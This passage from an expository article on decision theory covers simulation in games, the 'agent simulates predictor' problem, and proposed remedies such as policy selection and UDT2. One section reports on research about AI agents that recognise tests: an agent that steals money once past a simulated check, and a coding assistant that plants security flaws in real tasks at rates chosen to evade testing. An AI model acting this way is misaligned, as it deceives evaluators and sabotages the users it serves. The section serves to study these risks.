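This equilibrium requires that the robot not know how far Alice trusts it. If it could see her choice before acting, Bob could program it to defect whenever she gives partial trust and to cooperate 83.3% of the time when she gives full trust. Partial trust would then no longer protect her, full trust would again be worth nothing, and she would have no reason to pay for a simulation.

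Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that learning only the simulated player's probabilities cannot add an equilibrium that is better for both players than those of the original game. This holds when the simulated player sees the simulator's move before replying and never chooses a reply when another would be better for both. The simulated player can treat the simulator as harshly as possible after every move except one, and after that move leave it with only what it could have secured anyway. A simulator who expects this won't pay to simulate. The result covers the simple trust game because the robot's choice matters only when Alice has trusted it, so it loses nothing by acting as if it had seen her do so.

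The theorem describes another case in which an ability harms the player who has it. A robot that can tell partial trust from full trust has more information and more strategies, yet Bob would earn more by sending one that can't, provided he could convince Alice of this.

Learning less can be better for the simulator as well. If Alice can see only the probabilities of Bob's moves, Bob can protect his savings with a randomly generated password and safely go into business with her. Kovařík and colleagues combine the password problem with partial trust to build a game in which simulating probabilities adds an equilibrium that is better for both players, while simulating actual moves doesn't. So neither kind of simulation is always better. Simulating probabilities can also help when players have to agree on one of several ventures and then face a problem of trust within it.

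### Unreliable simulation and players who can spot it

In both models, only one player can simulate the other, the results are never wrong, and neither player sets the price. In practice, Bob could hand over fake source code, or change the program after Alice has examined it. He could also make the robot easier to analyse, but even if he paid Alice to analyse it, she would be tempted to do a careless job and keep the money.

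*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) drops the assumption that only one player can simulate. All the players together watch a simulation of their own situation, in which the simulated players may be watching a further simulation. This is equivalent to an endlessly repeated game in which later rounds count for less, so it can support cooperation, but also outcomes worse than any equilibrium of the original game.

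The most fragile assumption may be that the simulated player can't tell a simulation from a real interaction. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives the example of an AI agent managing someone's money. The agent gets 1 from investing the money and 3 from stealing it. The owner first runs the agent in a simulation and uses it only if it invests there. If the agent can't tell which run is real, it has to invest with the same probability *x* in both. It passes the test with probability *x* and then gets *x* + 3(1 − *x*) on average, so its expected payoff is 3*x* − 2*x*². This is highest at *x* = 3/4, where it equals 9/8. The agent then passes the test with probability 3/4 and, if it passes, steals with probability 1/4. If it could recognise the simulation, it would invest there, steal afterwards and get 3.

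*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends problems of this kind to repeated tests in several scenarios. An agent may then behave well in one scenario because it hopes to misbehave in another. But the paper fixes the tester's strategy in advance, so the tester no longer has to decide whether looking is worth the cost, which was Alice's central question.

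*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of how much depends on recognising the test. A company tests a coding assistant on 1,000 tasks and, if it finds no deliberate security flaw, uses it on 10,000 real ones. Suppose the assistant values only the flaws it can plant in real tasks. If it can't tell tests from real tasks, its best strategy is to plant a flaw in each task with probability 1/1,001. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it plants about ten flaws on average in the real tasks. If it always recognises a test, it passes them all and sabotages all 10,000 real tasks. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode.

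An assistant that can only sometimes tell a test from a real task can be nearly as hard to catch as one that always can. Suppose 30% of real tasks contain something that could never appear in a test. The assistant can behave perfectly until it sees such a sign, so it can pass any number of tests and still sabotage about 3,000 real tasks. Running more tests doesn't help the company. If instead tests often contain signs that they are tests, the assistant has reason to misbehave when it sees no such sign, because the task is then probably real. The company can still catch it with tests that look real, and running more of them can improve the odds. This all assumes that the company can recognise a planted flaw. If the assistant can do harm that looks like good work or an honest mistake, it can pass even a test it can't distinguish from a real task.

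## Proposed remedies and whether the problem is a fair test

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no decision theory can do well on every problem, because someone could always devise one that pays only people who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. They therefore aim to do well only on *fair* problems, in which an agent's payoff depends on what it decides, or would decide in other circumstances, but not on how it reaches the decision. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor considers only whether the chooser takes one box. "Agent simulates predictor" (ASP) is harder to classify, and some people who have worked on it think that a theory could fail it and still be good.

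### Whether ASP is fair

Chris Leong raised this question on LessWrong in 2018. A weak predictor can follow only simple reasoning. Suppose two choosers both take one box, the first almost at once and the second after a calculation much too complex for the predictor to follow. The predictor foresees the first choice and fills the box, but it may leave the box empty for the second chooser, in which case the two get different amounts for the same decision.

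By that standard, an ordinary Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor isn't quite fair either. A predictor who reads faces will misjudge practised poker players more often than people who blush, so a poker player who takes one box is more likely to find it empty. A rule strict enough to exclude ASP would also exclude versions of Newcomb's problem with most predictors that could really exist.

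Wei Dai suggested calling a problem fair if it captures something about a real one, as ASP does for bargaining. Leong replied that real problems can be unfair, because in some games other players have a reason to get rid of anyone who becomes too rational, and a decision theory can't be blamed for that. Leong wanted a definition of fairness to identify problems that a single algorithm could handle optimally, and credited earlier attempts at this with leading to CDT and TDT.

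Leong suspected that a theory that did well on ASP would do badly on other problems. Wei Dai answered that one could combine two specialised theories by adding a first step that identifies the kind of problem the agent faces and picks the right theory for it. This would work if recognising a problem took no computing, but in ASP it might take so much that the predictor could no longer predict what the chooser would do.

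Slepnev agreed with Leong that ASP doesn't seem fair in spirit. He had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT: games in which a single player makes a series of moves, programs that can use a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic, which deals with what a system can prove. He considered the three basically equivalent and said ASP fits none of them. But he had found no class that covers ordinary programs without oracles, and left open whether someone could define a better one.

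ASP looks fairer when the chooser and the predictor face it many times and both know what happened in all the earlier cases. If the predictor learns from this record and the chooser keeps taking one box, the predictor will eventually expect one-boxing, whatever the chooser's source code looks like. The series is then fair because only the chooser's policy matters, but a single case with no record to learn from is still open to Leong's objection.

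Another critic had joked about a "predictor" with one line of code, which makes it always defect, and a comment claiming that it defects only because it knows you will. The weaker a predictor is, the more it resembles this program, which nobody should give up $1,000 to influence. A defender of ASP conceded that a chooser should ignore a predictor below some level of strength. The remedies below are for predictors above that level, which can foresee a choice if the chooser makes it in a simple enough way.

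### Deciding before simulating

Nesov proposed that the chooser decide quickly, using only a small part of its computing power, so that the predictor can follow its reasoning. He sketched this remedy in terms of proofs.

In 2010, Wei Dai posed a problem that puts numbers on this, and he later reposted it in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. The predictor simulates the chooser exactly for 10^100 steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulated chooser settles on one box within that time. The real chooser has 10^200 steps to decide.

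On a smaller scale, suppose the chooser has 1,000,000 steps, the predictor has 1,000, and, for simplicity, simulating a step takes one step. The chooser needs 200 steps to understand the rules and another 1,000 to run the predictor's program.

| Step at which the chooser settles | What it knows by then | Opaque box | Its choice and payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50** | Not even the rules | Full if it guesses "one box", otherwise empty | One box for $1,000,000, or both for $1,000 |
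| **500** | The rules but not the prediction | Full if it settles on one box | One box, $1,000,000 |
| **1,100** | That the predictor has run out of steps | Empty | Both boxes, $1,000 |
| **1,200 or later** | The prediction | Empty | Both boxes, $1,000 |

A chooser that stops between step 200 and step 1,000 can work out that one-boxing earns more, and the predictor can see its choice. A chooser that settled on one box at step 1,100 would get nothing, even though the same choice at step 500 earns a million. To win, the chooser can use at most 0.1% of its computing power on the decision.

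Drescher's predictor reasons about the chooser in general terms, so it can sometimes do better than its step count suggests. If a program settles on one box at step 500 and then spends 999,500 steps on calculations that can't change that choice, the predictor doesn't have to follow them. The chooser can therefore keep calculating for any number of steps if it fixes its choice early.

Slepnev thought the idea might one day lead to a nice solution, but he didn't know how to state it in general. A chooser that searches for proofs may have no suitable moment to stop. It has to act early enough to prove that the predictor can still follow it, but only after searching long enough to check that the predictor won't prove anything false. Without that check, it can't rule out getting more by waiting. Checking everything the predictor might prove probably takes more time than the predictor has. A chooser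 that works with probabilities has more freedom about when to stop, because it can learn to trust the predictor without checking every proof.

### Choosing a policy early and acting later

If the agent decides at step 500, the other 999,500 steps have no effect on its choice, which would be a waste in most problems. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Abram Demski, 2017) proposes a way to use them. The agent reasons with a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. An agent with *n* steps first runs the inductor for a much smaller number of steps, *f*(*n*), and picks the policy that looks best by those early probabilities. It then runs the inductor for all *n* steps and takes the action the policy prescribes for the results.

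In the example, an agent that picks its policy at step 500 would choose to take one box whatever it learns later. If nobody is predicting the agent, it could choose the policy of acting on its best later estimate, and would lose nothing by choosing early.

Demski's method solves ASP if the agent picks its policy well within the predictor's limit. The predictor can then rerun the selection and respond to the policy it finds. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks the chance of one-boxing is at least 95%, the best policy is to take both boxes just under 5% of the time, which earns about $1,000,050 on average. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to that chance, one-boxing 95% of the time earns an average of $950,050, less than the $1,000,000 from always one-boxing, so the agent always takes one box.

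The result is less certain in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Demski thinks one plausible outcome is that each agent cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it estimates for the other. Two agents doing this would push each other towards full cooperation. But this isn't an equilibrium, because either agent could gain by cooperating slightly less often than the other.

Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing *f*. The method also fails on a problem called Troll Bridge for any *f* that keeps growing. In this problem, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying put. The agent occasionally chooses at random in order to learn, and if it crosses on one of these occasions, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The agent can reason that if it could prove that crossing yields 0, it would cross only at random, so crossing would yield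 0. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing yields 0, so it stays put and gets 5 forever. Demski had only a proof sketch, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted the argument in a comment.

### Judging policies with limited reasoning

Another proposal limits the strength of the reasoning an agent uses to compare policies. It treats a strong agent as the successor of a weaker program, the precursor, which had to decide what kind of agent to build. The successor looks for the policy that the precursor would have expected to do best. To estimate this, it uses only about as much computing power as the precursor had. If the predictor in ASP is at least as strong as the precursor, it can work out which policy the successor will pick. The successor therefore picks one-boxing, and the predictor fills the box.

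This depends on having the right precursor. In the example, a precursor with 500 steps would do well against a predictor with 1,000 but not against one with 300. A much weaker precursor would be safe against more predictors but would judge policies badly, and one with fewer than 200 steps wouldn't understand the problem. The proposal also requires probabilities for mathematical statements, which the person who proposed it admitted were still mostly wishful thinking.

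### Treating one case as a round in a series

Asymptotic decision theory, which a contributor called Diffractor wrote up on LessWrong in 2018, evaluates a strategy by its results over an endless series of similar problems. Applied to ASP, this gives the predictor a history of choices from which it can learn the chooser's policy. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if the chooser took one box in the previous round. A chooser that takes both boxes gains $1,000 now and loses $1,000,000 in the next round. That is worthwhile only if it values a payoff one round away at less than a thousandth of the same payoff now.

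*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) applies similar reasoning to games that players face only once. A chess player who imagines moving a bishop, and sees that this would lose the game, leaves the bishop where it is. The real game depends on the imaginary one, which therefore comes earlier in what Demski calls logical time. Similarly, an agent can work through smaller versions of its problem, such as the same game with less time to think, and treat them as earlier rounds. Two players who do this can play tit for tat in a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

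Repeating the problem helps less if the last round is predictable. A predictor that only extrapolates from the past will still fill the box in that round, so the chooser can take both boxes for $1,001,000. But a predictor that anticipates the last round will expect two-boxing and leave the box empty. As in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, the same reasoning can then extend to each earlier round, leading to two-boxing throughout the series.

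One defender of the learning approach said that an agent with little concern for later rounds is right to take both boxes, since it prefers $1,000 now. Demski replied that the problem doesn't depend on patience, because if both parties have time to think before the first round, even a weak predictor may get that round right, and a predictable one-boxer would then earn more immediately. The defender asked how the chooser could know that the predictor would be right the first time. The chooser would have to learn this somehow, perhaps by meeting many predictors in turn, and then the case would be part of a series again.

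Even a long series doesn't teach every kind of learner to take one box. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied reinforcement learners that estimate the value of each act from experience and choose accordingly. They proved that such a learner can't settle on a policy unless every act it chooses is the best one *given* that policy. One-boxing doesn't meet this condition when the predictor responds to the learner's policy. If the predictor expects one-boxing, a learner that occasionally tries both boxes will find that they pay $1,000 more.

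A learner can do better if it treats running a long calculation as an act with consequences of its own. Suppose it plays a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a predictor that can simulate it, except when it runs programs that need more computing power than the predictor has. The learner can discover from experience that if it avoids such programs and cooperates, the predictor cooperates too, which guarantees the learner a payoff of 3 a round. It may also learn exactly how the predictor's move depends on its own internal state, but that knowledge guarantees a payoff of only 1, so it has no reason to use it.

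Repetition also brings back an old difficulty, which is that almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium of a repeated game, including one in which the players nearly always defect. Demski notes that the usual tools do little to explain how rational players would avoid the bad equilibria, and that asymptotic decision theory had so far produced no good results about games.

### UDT2

In January 2011, Wei Dai proposed a remedy in which the agent itself decides how long to think. He called it UDT2 and illustrated it with his one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Player A has 10^100 steps and player B has far more, so B is likely to simulate A and then defect.

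Wei Dai proposed that A rewrite itself as a program, K, which simulates the original two players and cooperates only if both turn themselves into K within a time limit. B can still simulate A and learn that it has become K, but B can also see that A will defect unless B becomes K in time. B gets 3 by becoming K and at most 1 otherwise, so knowing what A has done no longer gives B a reason to defect.

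To find programs like K, a UDT2 agent regularly interrupts its mathematical reasoning. It considers what would happen if it turned into each possible program at that moment, and becomes the one with the best expected result. One option is to continue thinking and ask again at the next interruption. An earlier version of UDT chose only a rule for responding to inputs, and ignored the time spent choosing it.

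Wei Dai wrote that UDT2 seems to solve ASP but left out the details. In the step-count example, suppose the agent interrupts itself every 100 steps. At step 100, it doesn't yet understand the problem, so it continues. At step 200, it can see that the predictor will fill the box if it becomes a one-boxer now, and will leave the box empty if it waits too long. It can become a one-boxer then or at any later interruption up to step 1,000.

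Demski saw no problem that his own method solves and UDT2 would be expected to get wrong, but he noted that nobody had defined UDT2 precisely. An agent following UDT2 must decide whether to keep thinking while its estimates are still poor. In the two-player game, both players also have to find the same K. If B chooses a program with a slightly different time limit, A will defect, much as CliqueBot defects against a program that differs from it by one space. Wei Dai himself was not very happy with UDT2, and said in 2018 that it was less elegant than he had hoped.

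### How early to stop

In some problems, an agent does worse if it is easy to predict. In another of Wei Dai's 2010 examples, a predictor uses 10^100 steps, and any shortcuts it can find, to predict which of a million boxes the chooser will take. It puts $1 million in every box except that one. The chooser has 10^100 + 10^50 steps but no copy of the predictor's program. A chooser that decides quickly gets nothing, whereas one whose choice the predictor can only guess has a 99.9999% chance of getting $1 million. The chooser therefore has to calculate for longer than the predictor can follow.

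Similarly, in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with 1,000 steps, a player that settles on a move at step 500 loses every time, though settling at that step earns a million dollars in the ASP example. Nesov's remedy therefore can't be a general rule.

Policy selection and UDT2 work better because an agent can decide early to use the result of a long calculation. The opponent may foresee this policy and still be unable to work out the agent's move. But the agent must recognise early whether the game rewards or punishes being predictable. Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for problems like ASP at the start and deciding as soon as one is found. Demski answered that the agent's first estimates would be too poor to detect such problems reliably or to decide what to do about them.

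The table below applies several versions of *f* to the example, in which a chooser with 1,000,000 steps has to pick its policy between steps 200 and 1,000:

| Rule for *f*(*n*) | Step at which the chooser picks its policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **log₂ *n*** | 20 | Too early to understand the rules |
| ***n*^(1/3)** | 100 | Too early to understand the rules |
| ***n*^0.4** | 251 | One box, $1,000,000 |
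| ***n*^(2/3)** | 10,000 | Too late for the predictor to follow |

Demski suggests the logarithm as one possible choice, and his results concern what happens as *n* grows without limit. Suppose the predictor has √*n* steps. The cube-root rule then works once the chooser has 8 million steps, but the logarithmic rule doesn't work until the chooser has 2^200, or about 10^60. A slower-growing rule works against more kinds of weak predictor, but needs a larger *n* before it works.

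No fixed stopping point works for every problem. Whatever step the designer picks, a predictor could run out of steps before reaching it, or a problem could take longer to understand. If a problem takes 2,000 steps to understand and the predictor has only 1,000, any stopping point late enough to understand the problem is too late for the predictor to reach.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed adding another stage, in which an even earlier state of the inductor decides how to choose the policy. Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the problem, replied that adding stages protects better against learning too much, but also lets a very ignorant early stage make more silly decisions.

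A more practical suggestion is to have the agent spend the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems, where it could learn to recognise when deciding early leads to a better outcome. It could then find a reasonable stopping point without being told one. But it may not learn this until after the predictor has run out of steps, and then the best it can do is take both boxes.

Halpern and Pass's *Algorithmic Rationality* shows that games in which computation reduces a player's payoff need not have a Nash equilibrium, even if players know the exact reduction. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose that choosing at random reduces a player's payoff slightly more than always playing the same move. A player who randomises could then do better by always playing whichever move does best against the opponent's strategy, so nobody randomises in equilibrium. But if both players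 use fixed moves, at least one of them could do better by switching.

### Recent criticism of updatelessness

UDT does not update on observations, and policy selection and UDT2 are both attempts to extend this to calculations. By 2023, Wei Dai was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track, as he wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. One reason was that it remained unclear how an agent could be updateless about logic.

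It is much easier to be updateless about a coin toss than about a calculation. Before the toss, the agent can write down what to do for heads and for tails, and then follow that plan. With a calculation, the later agent will know mathematics that the earlier one couldn't anticipate, so the earlier agent has to hand control to a more powerful program that it doesn't fully understand.

In 2024, Soto argued in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that there is a basic trade-off between the benefits of learning something and the strategic benefits of not responding to it. Soto takes the puzzle in which a predictor asks for $100 after a coin toss, and replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi. An agent that doesn't know the digit would commit to paying, but an agent that updates on calculations will refuse once it works out the digit and finds that it has lost. But the digit might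 be useful for many other purposes, and the agent can't tell in advance which of them will matter.

One apparent solution is to learn everything and then decide which facts to use. Soto replies that if this decision depends on all the facts, the agent has already lost the strategic benefit. If it doesn't depend on them, the agent is just being updateless. Soto's work with Demski left the choice of what to update on as a free parameter, just as policy selection leaves *f* open.

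Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent does not need to avoid information, because it responds to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepted this description but said that it does not solve the problem. The earlier self must decide which facts may influence later choices, and can decide badly because it knows so little. Agents that start with different beliefs may also make incompatible decisions about this, which can lead to commitment races.

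Yudkowsky usually expects sufficiently intelligent agents to find ways to coordinate. Soto thinks this confuses tasks that get easier as an agent improves, such as beating a human at Go, with tasks that don't, such as beating a copy of itself. More intelligent agents may find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share, and it is uncertain which effect will be larger.

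*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats updateless choices as keeping one's word. In its example, a predictor rescues a traveler only if it expects the traveler to pay $1,000 on reaching the city. The traveler pays on arrival because it would have been worth committing to pay beforehand. This framing makes the choice easier to understand, but in ASP it is also unclear how much the chooser should work out before committing. At step 50 the chooser doesn't yet know what to promise, but after step 1,000 it is too late to promise anything.

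One reader of Soto's article proposed giving up updatelessness about logic. The agent would stay updateless about observations but update on everything it calculates, so it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. The reader accepted that this agent would lose money in problems like the one about pi, but thought such problems were probably uncommon and that the agent could sometimes avoid the loss by committing in advance. Soto replied that bargaining could create equivalent problems, and that the agent would have to make such commitments before it had thought much about anything. In ASP, this agent gets only $1,000, as the original UDT does.
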